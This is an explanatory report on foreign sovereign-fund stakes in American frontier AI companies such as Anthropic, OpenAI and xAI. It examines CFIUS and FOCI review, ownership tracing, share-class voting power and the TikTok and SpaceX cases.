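# Foreign Ownership of Frontier AI Companies: National-Security Review and the TikTok Precedent

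## Who owns frontier AI companies and why ownership became a security question

Frontier AI companies train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all sold shares to investors abroad, including sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). Governments have long reviewed foreign purchases of things like ports, telephone networks and arms makers, and many can attach conditions to a deal, block it, or order the buyer to sell. The American reviewing body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of officials from several government departments.

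Foreign shareholdings in AI developers drew little attention while the companies were small. They drew more in 2025 and 2026, as single funding rounds grew to tens of billions of dollars and funds from the Persian Gulf and Singapore began investing regularly.

### What a frontier AI company holds

A share in a company is mainly a claim on its profits. Ownership of a frontier AI company raises a security question because of four other things the company holds.

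A frontier AI company's most valuable assets are its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They cost enormous sums to produce, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on their own machines. A thief can also train the model further to remove its safeguards, and the company that built it cannot switch the copy off.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. The industry measures it in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its May 2026 funding round also listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. A state might care about compute because it wants to build its own models, or because whoever hosts or finances another country's data centres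 may be able to withhold them.

AI companies also hold their users' conversations. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer, or keep to themselves, and businesses enter source code, contracts and plans. Alfred Lin, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and an investor in Anthropic, praised the company's model in the same announcement, saying that "Claude is learning how businesses actually operate". That information could also interest an intelligence service, particularly since more than 500 customers were each paying Anthropic over $1 million a year by February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE.

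The newest of the four is knowledge of security flaws. A flaw that a program's maker has not yet fixed can let attackers into any computer that runs the program. Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it broadly. SiliconANGLE reported that the company's researchers had used the model to find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Until software makers fix them, a list of such flaws is valuable to professional hackers, including those who work for governments.

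Buying shares does not in itself give an investor access to any of this. A fund with one or two per cent of a company does not get a copy of the weights or a login to the chat records. To get closer, it would need something more, such as a board seat, a contractual right to information, a commercial deal alongside the investment, or a company so worried about its next funding round that it is reluctant to refuse a favour. The percentage a foreign state holds is therefore a poor measure of the risk on its own, though it is usually the figure that headlines report.

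### Foreign money, foreign services and foreign dependence

Public argument about "foreign AI" tends to run together three situations that put different people in a position to do harm.

Qatar's state fund owns shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic is still a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, and American courts and regulators can reach its managers. The worry is that the investor might gain influence or access from inside the company. Investment review suits cases like this because the government can examine the transaction and impose conditions on the investor. China also guards its AI developers this way, and in 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus.

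When a foreign-owned AI service operates in the country, its owner controls the whole business and answers to another government. An American who uses a chatbot run from China sends conversations to a company that Chinese authorities can compel to hand them over. Often nobody has bought a domestic company, so a law written to review acquisitions may not apply.

A country can depend on foreign AI companies without any cross-border ownership. A European ministry that uses an American model for its paperwork may own no part of the supplier, and the supplier may own nothing in Europe except a sales office. The ministry still risks losing the service or having a foreign government change its terms. Anthropic treats this as a current business risk. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the documents for the company's share sale warned that Washington might restrict AI companies' dealings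 with Chinese entities and that Beijing might respond by limiting access to American models. A forced sale of shares would do little for a customer like the ministry, which needs a second supplier or its own system.

One investor can appear in more than one of these situations. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's technology fund owns shares in American AI developers and plans up to three gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral, which would get priority access. The project would put foreign money into French infrastructure, but a reviewer who asked only whether the money was foreign would miss that it may also lessen French dependence on American companies.

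Lawyers and politicians routinely cite TikTok, the short-video app built by the Chinese company ByteDance, when they ask what could be done about a foreign stake in AI. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. No other government action against a foreign-owned consumer technology service has gone so far through legislation, litigation and an actual change of ownership. However, TikTok was foreign-owned, while most of the money now under discussion is for foreign minority stakes in American companies managed in the United States.

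### Why the cost of training drew in state funds

Few investors can provide as much money as frontier AI companies now seek. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute by June 2026, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In October the company disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, 2026). Using the final prospectus, Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) put contractual commitments of every kind at roughly $900 billion, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

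OpenAI is in much the same position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called a public listing the company's most likely path because of the capital it needs. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) said that OpenAI had few other places to look for that capital.

Venture capital, the usual source of money for young technology companies, is small compared with these needs. Startups worldwide, some 6,000 of them, raised about $300 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase data cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. Anthropic's round in May came to $65 billion, more than a fifth of that quarterly total. A sovereign wealth fund can easily supply a large part of such a round. The Qatar Investment Authority manages more than $580 billion, as Darasha reported,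 and state funds seldom need their money back as soon as venture funds do.

Anthropic's conduct is the clearest evidence of how attractive Gulf money was. Semafor reported that the company first ruled out such money on national-security and moral grounds, then reversed itself. The reversal came in September 2025, when Anthropic (2025) raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation and named Qatar's fund as a "significant" investor. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that the company had previously ignored.

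Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion, including proceeds from a private sale to suppliers and the underwriters' extra shares. That more than covers the coming year's commitments but is only about an eighth of the total. The listing also lets foreign funds become owners by buying shares on the exchange, without asking the company for a place in a funding round.

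### MGX

MGX is the fund with the widest reach. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, conceived it in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT set off a global scramble over AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It began work in 2024. Its founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi group that builds AI systems and cloud computing. MGX aims to have more than $100 billion in assets.

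Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the chairman of MGX, is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. For an American reviewer, this is the most awkward fact about the fund. Officials sit on the boards of many state funds, but the usual reassurance is that the funds seek returns and leave strategy to the ministries. That is harder to say of MGX because its chairman is responsible for his country's security, which removes a layer of separation that a reviewer would otherwise ask about. His role is not evidence that MGX has misused a holding. The fund's stated motives are commercial, and Semafor interprets it as part of Abu Dhabi's effort to diversify its economy with AI.

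MGX also invests money from outside investors. Its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above target, and its backers include institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. The fund had by then invested in 14 companies, including TikTok. MGX is therefore an investor in both TikTok, the often-cited precedent, and the AI companies to which people want to apply that precedent.

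### The known holdings in late 2026

MGX owns stakes in three competitors: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, which Varghese writes was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, and bought more of Anthropic in the November share sale. Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. xAI's shareholders became SpaceX shareholders when the two companies merged, so xAI's Gulf investors now own part of a company that launches American military satellites.

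Singapore invests through GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, and Temasek, a state-owned investment company. GIC has drawn far less comment than the Gulf funds, although CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) ranks it among Anthropic's biggest backers.

SoftBank, a private Japanese technology investor, has the largest known foreign holding in OpenAI. It led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025 and said at the end of that year that it owned about 11 per cent of the company. That percentage is out of date because OpenAI has since issued many new shares and SoftBank has bought more.

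| Company and round | Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Foreign investors include | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | up to $40bn | $300bn | SoftBank (lead) | SoftBank |
| OpenAI | 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | MGX (co-lead), SoftBank | Varghese; O'Brien |
| Anthropic, Series F | September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | Qatar Investment Authority, GIC | Anthropic; Bloomberg Law |
| Anthropic, Series G | February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | GIC and MGX (among the leads), Qatar Investment Authority | Varghese; Darasha |
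| Anthropic, Series H | May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | GIC (co-lead), MGX, Temasek, Qatar Investment Authority, Samsung, SK hynix | Anthropic; Darasha |
| Anthropic, public offering and private sale | November 2026 | $81.3bn and $26bn | just under $1.8tn after the first day | MGX; TSMC Partners in the private sale | CBS News; Zinner; CNA |
| xAI | 2026 | $20bn | not announced | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, HUMAIN | Varghese; Semafor |

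The amounts in the table are for whole rounds, and the state funds' individual contributions are mostly undisclosed. Anthropic's announcement of the May round gives no figure for GIC, Temasek or MGX, and Qatar's fund has disclosed its three investments in Anthropic but not their amounts.

A spokesperson told Bloomberg that MGX's stake in Anthropic showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November, so the stake must be worth more than that. At that price, all of Anthropic's shares, including those still owed to employees and others, were worth just under $1.8 trillion. MGX therefore owns more than one per cent of the company. The exact percentage depends on what MGX paid, which it has not said.

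Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, by Zinner's reading of the prospectus, and neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration statement for the offering, a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Ownership and voting power are unusually separate at Anthropic, so a list of its investors is a weak guide to who controls it.

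The list is also incomplete. Hussain Sajwani, the Emirati chairman of the property developer DAMAC, is not known to have taken part in any of these rounds. He bought Anthropic shares for $50 million in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling off its assets, and he now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Sajwani has talked openly about his purchase, but other holders have had reasons to conceal their stakes, including Chinese investors who invested in SpaceX through intermediaries.

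## Tracing the owners and measuring their control

To judge a foreign stake, a reviewer first has to find out who holds it and what it allows the holder to do. Announcements of funding rounds are of limited help, partly because they leave out anyone who invested through someone else's fund. The reviewer starts from the company's own list of shareholders, traces each fund or shell company to the people or governments behind it, and records the rights each of them has.

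### From the shareholder list to the people behind it

A private company keeps a capitalisation table, or cap table, which lists everyone who holds its shares directly. Government reviewers can ask for it, while outsiders usually have to piece it together from announcements and court records. The reviewer needs each holder's legal name and place of incorporation, the class and number of its shares, the date of purchase and the name of whoever signed. Options and convertible loans belong on the list too, because they can become shares.

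Most of the large entries will be funds. In a typical fund, a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply most of the money, so the reviewer has to investigate both. The owners of the general partner decide how the fund votes. The limited partners may have no vote, but they share in the profits and may receive information. The reviewer would have to investigate both groups at MGX, which invests outsiders' money under Sheikh Tahnoon's chairmanship.

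The reviewer then repeats this for every company or fund that turns up, stopping only at a named person, a government or a listed company with no dominant shareholder. CFIUS traces ownership through corporate layers in this way, according to Compute Law Blog's *CFIUS and foreign investment review for AI data center deals*, an unofficial guide to the regulations. The guide cites MineOne, which bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming in 2022. Chinese nationals ultimately owned most of MineOne, and CFIUS learned of the purchase only because a member of the public reported it.

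### What each holder can do

CFIUS defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, even if the holder has never used that power. An owner can have control without a majority of the shares. In an example from Compute Law Blog, a state fund with 30 per cent of the shares and two board members would almost certainly have control.

The committee can also review smaller holdings if the company handles sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data. This applies when the investor gets non-public technical information, a place on the board (even as a non-voting observer), the right to nominate a director, or a part in decisions about the technology or data. There is no minimum percentage, so a fund with 1 per cent and an observer seat may need review when a passive fund with 9 per cent does not.

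The list should also include vetoes over budgets, senior appointments or new share issues, which are usually set out in a shareholders' agreement rather than the company's charter. It should cover supply contracts too, as well as loans, because a lender can demand concessions when the borrower needs more time to repay. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, and Anthropic called them "strategic infrastructure partners". Their leverage comes from the memory chips Anthropic needs and would be much the same if they owned no shares.

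### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and a holder's influence depends more on the class than on the number of shares. Anthropic's October 2026 filing describes the classes as follows.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F (one share) | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of the other directors | None |
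| A | The public, investors and the founders | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock not to expect their votes to decide anything (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their share of the vote. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies that there are roughly 17 billion shares overall. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company,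 and they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of that.

A foreign fund's share of the vote is therefore smaller than its share of the company. Amazon, Google and the benefit fund together hold about a third of Anthropic in non-voting Class N shares. If they hold all of that class, Class A makes up the other two-thirds. An investor with 6.7 per cent of the company, all of it in Class A, would then own a tenth of that class and cast about 5 per cent of the general vote. It would have no say in electing the majority of directors, whom the trust chooses. A review of foreign influence at Anthropic should examine the trustees at least as closely as the shareholders.

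These proportions can change without a foreign investor buying anything. The founders' share disappears if their holding company has fewer than three founders left for 90 days, and Class A would then carry the whole general vote. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their share follows the split among the public's Class A votes, which roughly doubles the weight of every Class A holder on that question. Class N shares generally become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a foreign fund that bought Amazon's stake would get votes that Amazon never had.

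### The legal thresholds and what they would cost

American law has several numerical tests of ownership, and they measure different things.

| Threshold | Where it applies | What it measures | Cost at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Questionnaire for defence contractors | A foreign holder's share of any class of stock | $48bn |
| 20% | TikTok Act | The combined stake of people and companies based in foreign adversaries | $193bn |
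| 25% | Mandatory CFIUS filing | A foreign investor's voting interest in a company with sensitive technology, infrastructure or data | $241bn |
| 49% | Mandatory CFIUS filing, together with the 25% test | One foreign state's interest in that investor | Depends on the investor |

Anthropic raised $65 billion in a round that valued it at $965 billion, including the new money, so the investors together bought 6.7 per cent of the company. Large cloud companies had already committed about $15 billion of that money, which leaves about 5.2 per cent for everyone else. Even if all the other investors had been arms of the same foreign state, that state's stake would have been far below every threshold except the lowest.

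A quarter of the company would have cost about $241 billion at the same price, if existing shareholders had been willing to sell. Buying newly issued shares would have cost more, because the investor's money would have added to the company's value. Anthropic was worth $900 billion before the money arrived, so an investor would have needed to put in $300 billion to own a quarter of the resulting $1.2 trillion company. After the November listing, a quarter of the company was worth almost $450 billion.

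The filing test is based on votes, which makes it harder still to meet at Anthropic. To cast 25 per cent of the general vote, an investor would need just over half of Class A, or about a third of the whole company. That stake would be worth around $600 billion at November's price, more than Qatar's fund manages in total.

Even SoftBank held only about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, well short of a 20 per cent threshold, so percentage thresholds are unlikely to cover any of the state funds now investing. If the law applies to those funds, it will probably be because of the rights they negotiated.

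Compute Law Blog interprets the filing rule as combining the stakes of different arms of one state, so a sovereign fund and a state bank with 15 per cent each would have to file. The regulation is less clear, since it applies the 25 per cent test to a single foreign investor and combines a government's interests when determining who owns that investor. A cautious reviewer would check both the combined and the separate stakes against the threshold.

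### A holding two layers away

Suppose a foreign government owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a fund, which buys 30 per cent of an AI developer. The government's economic interest in the developer is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 10.8 per cent.

The CFIUS filing rule produces a different number because it treats an owner with at least half the votes in a company as owning all of it. The government therefore counts as owning the entire holding company and the entire fund, so its interest in the developer is 30 per cent and a filing is mandatory. The rule makes sense because whoever controls a fund can vote all the shares it holds, including those bought with other people's money.

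If the holding company owns only 40 per cent of the fund, the government's economic interest drops to 7.2 per cent. Under the rule, the government's interest in the fund is 40 per cent. This is below the 49 per cent threshold, so the rule no longer requires a filing, even though the fund still holds 30 per cent of the developer. For a fund with a general partner, the 49 per cent test applies to the government's interest in the general partner, so a state could supply nearly all the fund's money and remain below the threshold.

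The TikTok Act counts stakes that adversary owners hold "directly or indirectly" but gives no method of calculation. With a Chinese company at the top of the first example and a Cayman Islands fund at the bottom, the stake could be counted as 10.8 per cent, which is below the Act's threshold, or 30 per cent, which is above it. The Act also covers anyone subject to an adversary owner's direction or control, so a company could be covered even if the stake were below the threshold.

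### Stricter questions for defence contractors

Companies that handle classified information face separate rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, applies them. A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. This power can be indirect, as it can under the CFIUS rules.

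The contractor fills in a questionnaire that covers foreign holdings of 5 per cent or more, foreign directors, foreign debt and foreign income. The remedy depends on the answers. If a small foreign investor has no board seat, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified material may be enough. A foreign owner with real control may have to hand its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances. A contractor that cannot resolve the problem can lose its clearance and therefore its classified work.

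CFIUS examines a transaction, whereas these rules apply to the contractor for as long as it holds a clearance. They can therefore catch a change of ownership that nobody thought to report as a transaction, but they depend largely on the contractor knowing its shareholders and describing them honestly.

### SpaceX and its Chinese investors

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, builds spy satellites for the Pentagon. Most of what the public knows about SpaceX's Chinese shareholders comes from a lawsuit between two investors.

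Iqbaljit Kahlon runs Tomales Bay Capital, a firm that bought SpaceX shares, put them into funds and sold stakes in those funds. In 2021 he raised $50 million from Leo Group, a Shanghai company. A Leo executive later testified that Leo was told on the first call that "it would be best not to disclose the name of SpaceX". Leo named SpaceX in a regulatory filing anyway, the Chinese business press reported it, and SpaceX had the purchase cancelled. Years of litigation in Delaware followed.

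In March 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported Kahlon's testimony from that case. He said that SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors because of its defence work but found them "acceptable" if they came through offshore vehicles, typically in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong. Foreign investors often use such vehicles for tax reasons, but an American company preferring them is much more unusual. Of 13 lawyers and other experts ProPublica consulted, 12 had never heard of such a requirement and could think of no purpose except hiding Chinese ownership. The experts also offered a more innocent explanation, that SpaceX wanted to keep legal investments from attracting attention in the press and Congress.

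Kahlon also testified that some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", as ProPublica reported in October 2025. All the Chinese investors known before then had held their stakes through middlemen.

The names began to emerge in June 2026, after ProPublica won a court fight to unseal Kahlon's investor list. Elliott and Kaplan (2026), in *Before SpaceX IPO, Investors in China Secretly Acquired Stakes*, found that the list gave Russian, Hong Kong or mainland Chinese addresses for 12 or more investors. Each of them had put in between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021. Even $40 million was only about 0.12 per cent of SpaceX's $33.3 billion valuation in 2019.

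The concern with holdings of this size is access to information rather than votes, especially as Elon Musk had about 42 per cent of the equity and roughly 79 per cent of the votes, according to The Next Web (2026). At a 2021 meeting, Kahlon promised a potential Chinese investor quarterly business updates, visits to SpaceX and interviews with its chief financial officer, according to minutes described in the full article, which Asia Times republished. One investor on the list, David Su, co-founded a Beijing venture capital firm that has backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors. The firm said that Su had received no non-public information about SpaceX, and a lawyer for Tomales Bay said the same of its investors generally. The records do not show that anyone passed on secrets, that the investments broke the law or that the Chinese government directed them.

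Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the matter on 5 February 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They noted that no public source gave the percentage of SpaceX that was Chinese-owned. Their 11 questions covered the number of shares held by investors with ties to China, those investors' access to non-public information, and whether the Pentagon had ever conducted a FOCI review of the company. They asked for answers by 20 February, but no public reply had come to light by early December.

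SpaceX did not respond to ProPublica's questions for any of the three articles. The closest thing to an answer is testimony by its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, that the company had no formal policy on investors from adversary countries, only "preferences that kind of feel like a policy". He also said that he asked fund managers to avoid Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean money. In the public part of his testimony, nobody asked him whether Chinese money was acceptable if it came through an offshore route.

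SpaceX was stricter when it went public in June, barring investors in China and Hong Kong from the offering. Other American AI firms have also shut out Chinese investors, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026). Congress may now press for more. Fox News' *SpaceX hires Democratic lobbyists as Congress probes Musk's company* reported that SpaceX had hired five lobbyists as incoming Democratic lawmakers prepared to investigate it.

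### What a stock-exchange listing changes

A listing makes the largest owners easier to identify. The company must name its main shareholders in the prospectus, and anyone who later acquires more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares must report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Large investment managers, including foreign state funds such as Temasek, also report their American shareholdings every quarter. Their reports for the end of 2026, due in mid-February 2027, should give the first systematic view of who holds Anthropic's listed shares.

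Information on holdings below 5 per cent is less complete. Five per cent of Anthropic's Class A shares was worth roughly $60 billion in November, so a foreign investor could own tens of billions of dollars' worth without reaching the reporting threshold. Non-voting shares do not count towards that threshold. The company's share register is little help in identifying investors because brokers usually hold their customers' shares in the name of a central nominee.

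Once listed, the company also loses its power to choose its shareholders. While SpaceX was private, it could block sales of its shares, even between two outside parties. Its ban on Chinese and Hong Kong buyers applied only to the offering, and investors who received shares could sell them to almost anyone afterwards. But buying shares on an exchange does not bring a board seat, site visits or private briefings. The holders who most need watching after a listing are those who bought earlier and may still have the rights they negotiated.

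### Where tracing fails

Sometimes a reviewer cannot trace an investment to its owner. Kahlon's list includes a Delaware company named HAL9001 Partners Fund I, which invested roughly $10 million in 2020. ProPublica found the venture capitalist who had signed its incorporation papers, but he did not respond when asked who had supplied the money. A company with no named owner and no evident business except the investment is a warning sign. An American address does very little to prove that such a company is American-owned, and a reviewer should treat its ownership as unknown until someone documents it.

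An investor's address or citizenship can overstate or understate their ties to an adversary country. Tomales Bay's lawyer said that some investors with Chinese or Russian mailing addresses were citizens and residents of the United States or other non-adversary countries. Su's firm described him as a Singapore citizen living in Singapore, but according to a 2024 profile, he had spent almost all his time in China over the previous 20 years. When an investor's passport, home and business interests are tied to different countries, the reviewer should record all three and ask which government could pressure the investor.

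An owner can also split a holding among several vehicles so that each looks small. Shared addresses, signatories or purchase dates are the usual clues, though they may have an ordinary explanation. Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, a firm with an office in Qatar, put about $48 million into Kahlon's funds between 2017 and 2020, and a Cayman company with an address in Doha put in about $10 million more. Kahlon told SpaceX that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family. The records do not establish whether that money paid for these stakes, or whether the Bracket funds and the Cayman company were connected apart from their Qatar addresses.

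The hardest arrangements to find are those that don't appear on the shareholder list. An investor may have a private promise of briefings, or a contract with a bank that pays out as the shares rise while the bank remains the registered owner. Possible signs include a commercial agreement signed in the same week as the investment, a bank with an unusually large position, and sales material that offers more access than the share documents do. A reviewer working only from the shareholder list would have missed Kahlon's offer of visits and interviews, which was found in the minutes of a sales meeting.

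## Finding a legal power that reaches the case

A government can act on a foreign stake only if a law gives it power over that kind of deal. In the United States, the first place to look is CFIUS, because its reviews can end in a forced sale. Other laws matter mainly when no foreign investor has bought a stake in an American business, as with a chatbot run from abroad.

CFIUS did little more than observe foreign investment when it began in 1975, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026). In 1988 Congress gave the President power to block acquisitions, and a 2018 law extended reviews to some minority stakes. The Treasury Secretary chairs the nine-member committee, which includes the heads of the State, Defense and Commerce departments (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

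### The deals CFIUS covers

CFIUS can review deals that give a foreign buyer control, minority stakes that carry special rights, and some purchases of land near military sites, ports and airports.

A controlling stake can be small. In examples from the Treasury Department's 2020 regulations, a foreign company with 7 per cent of the votes has control if it can terminate the business's significant contracts, and one with 9 per cent has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. But a company with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution.

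The founders and the trust hold most of the voting power at Anthropic, so a foreign investor could hardly gain control by buying shares. It would more likely gain control through a contract that gave it a veto over budgets or senior appointments.

### Why an AI company usually counts as sensitive

A minority stake can be reviewed only if the business develops critical technology, runs certain critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data on American citizens. The regulations give good grounds for saying that frontier AI companies meet the data test, but weaker grounds for the common claim that they meet all three.

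Identifiable data is sensitive if it falls into one of ten categories and the company has held it on more than a million people at some point in the previous 12 months. The category for private messages fits chatbots poorly because it covers communications between users of a service. However, other categories cover people's physical and mental health and financial data that could reveal hardship. Users discuss both with chatbots, and a service with hundreds of millions of users would very probably hold such data on more than a million of them. The million-person threshold does not apply to a company that tailors its product to an intelligence or defence agency.

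Whether AI counts as a critical technology is less settled. The regulations do not list AI as such, though Compute Law Blog treats it as a controlled technology. They take their definition from export-control lists and include only items controlled for certain reasons. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added a category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Four months later the department announced that it would rescind the rule containing that category. In June 2026 it required export licences for two Anthropic models by sending the company a letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Whether a letter to one company makes its model a critical technology under the CFIUS definition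 is open to argument.

Some AI companies qualify in other ways. SpaceX, which owns xAI, qualifies because its rockets and military satellites are on the munitions list. A company that designs its own advanced chips may also qualify. The test covers businesses that make, design or test the technology, so a company that only buys the chips probably does not qualify.

The infrastructure test covers only assets listed in the regulations, such as large pipelines, strategic ports and internet exchange points. The 2020 list includes data centres that share a site with a submarine cable landing, but not data centres in general.

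Which test a company meets matters because an investor's access to technical information makes a stake reviewable only if the information concerns listed infrastructure or is needed to make a critical technology. If a model is not a critical technology, a foreign fund could receive detailed briefings on how the company trained it without triggering that rule. To stay outside review, the fund would still need to avoid a board or observer seat and any part in decisions about personal data. This is a serious weakness in the law for a company whose most valuable assets are its weights and training methods.

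### Which rights bring in a minority stake

An investor with a right to be consulted on a decision counts as taking part in it, even without a vote. In one of the Treasury Department's examples, a 4 per cent investment can be reviewed because the company must consult the investor before licensing a critical technology to others. Ordinary financial reports do not count as technical information, and neither does a bare notice that the company has finished a prototype.

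An investor can also acquire these rights later. A fund that buys 10 per cent passively and then receives a board seat has made a new reviewable transaction, even if it buys no more shares. A reviewer should therefore reexamine a state fund's investment in an AI company whenever their agreement changes.

Investors with sufficient ties to Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom can be exempt from the minority-stake rules, but not from review when they acquire control. The exemption does not cover the Gulf states, Singapore or Japan.

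Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Apart from the test for large state-backed stakes, the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* requires a filing when the business makes a critical technology that would need an export licence to go to the investor, or to a foreign owner with a large enough vote in that investor. The rule sets no minimum stake, but it applies only to investments that CFIUS can review. If a model counted as critical technology and needed a licence for the United Arab Emirates, an Emirati fund taking an observer seat would have to file at least 30 days before closing. A decision by export-control officials can therefore make a CFIUS filing compulsory. Compute Law Blog reports that the maximum fine for failing to file is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

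### What falls outside

The regulations leave out many of the arrangements through which foreign money reaches AI companies.

| Arrangement | Usual position | What could bring it within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake of 10% or less | Outside | A board or observer seat, technical access or a say in sensitive decisions |
| Shares bought on an exchange | Outside if the buyer is passive | The same rights, or a plan to exercise control |
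| Loan | Outside | A board seat, a share of profits, or a looming default that could hand over the business |
| Contract to buy or supply compute | Outside | A stake with rights, or control of the business that supplies the compute |
| New data centre or service built from scratch | Outside | A site close to a listed military installation |
| Money placed in an American-run fund | Outside | Power over the fund's decisions, or access to technical information |

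The compute row is an inference from an example about military vehicles. A foreign company that agrees to buy a manufacturer's entire annual output of armoured personnel carriers under a long-term contract has not made a reviewable acquisition. A contract for computing capacity seems to fall outside review for the same reason, no matter how dependent one party becomes on the other. A long lease is reviewable if the tenant runs the business as though it owned it.

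A passive investor with more than 10 per cent loses the specific exclusion, but CFIUS still cannot review the stake unless it brings control or one of the listed rights. The regulations also cover arrangements designed to evade review. A foreign investor gains no legal advantage by secretly giving an American the money to buy shares on its behalf, although CFIUS still has to discover the arrangement.

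CFIUS's annual report for 2025 contains weak evidence that state funds invest in AI without filing. Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic that September, yet Qatari investors made only one filing all year, a short declaration that may have concerned a different company. But the count would miss a filing made the following year or through a vehicle based elsewhere.

Some members of Congress have introduced bills to close what they see as gaps in the committee's jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. But passive investors were left out deliberately. Reviewing every foreign purchase of a listed share would be unworkable, and most of those buyers could not learn anything secret. Leaving out loans and compute contracts is harder to defend in AI, where a lender or supplier may have more leverage than a shareholder.

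### From filing to decision

The parties can begin by filing a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or reply that it cannot reach a conclusion on the information provided.

A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs more time, it can investigate for another 45, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. It normally investigates a deal that would give a foreign government control, unless it is satisfied earlier that the deal would do no harm. If CFIUS cannot resolve the risk, it can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide. On paper, the process takes at most 120 days from the day CFIUS accepts the notice.

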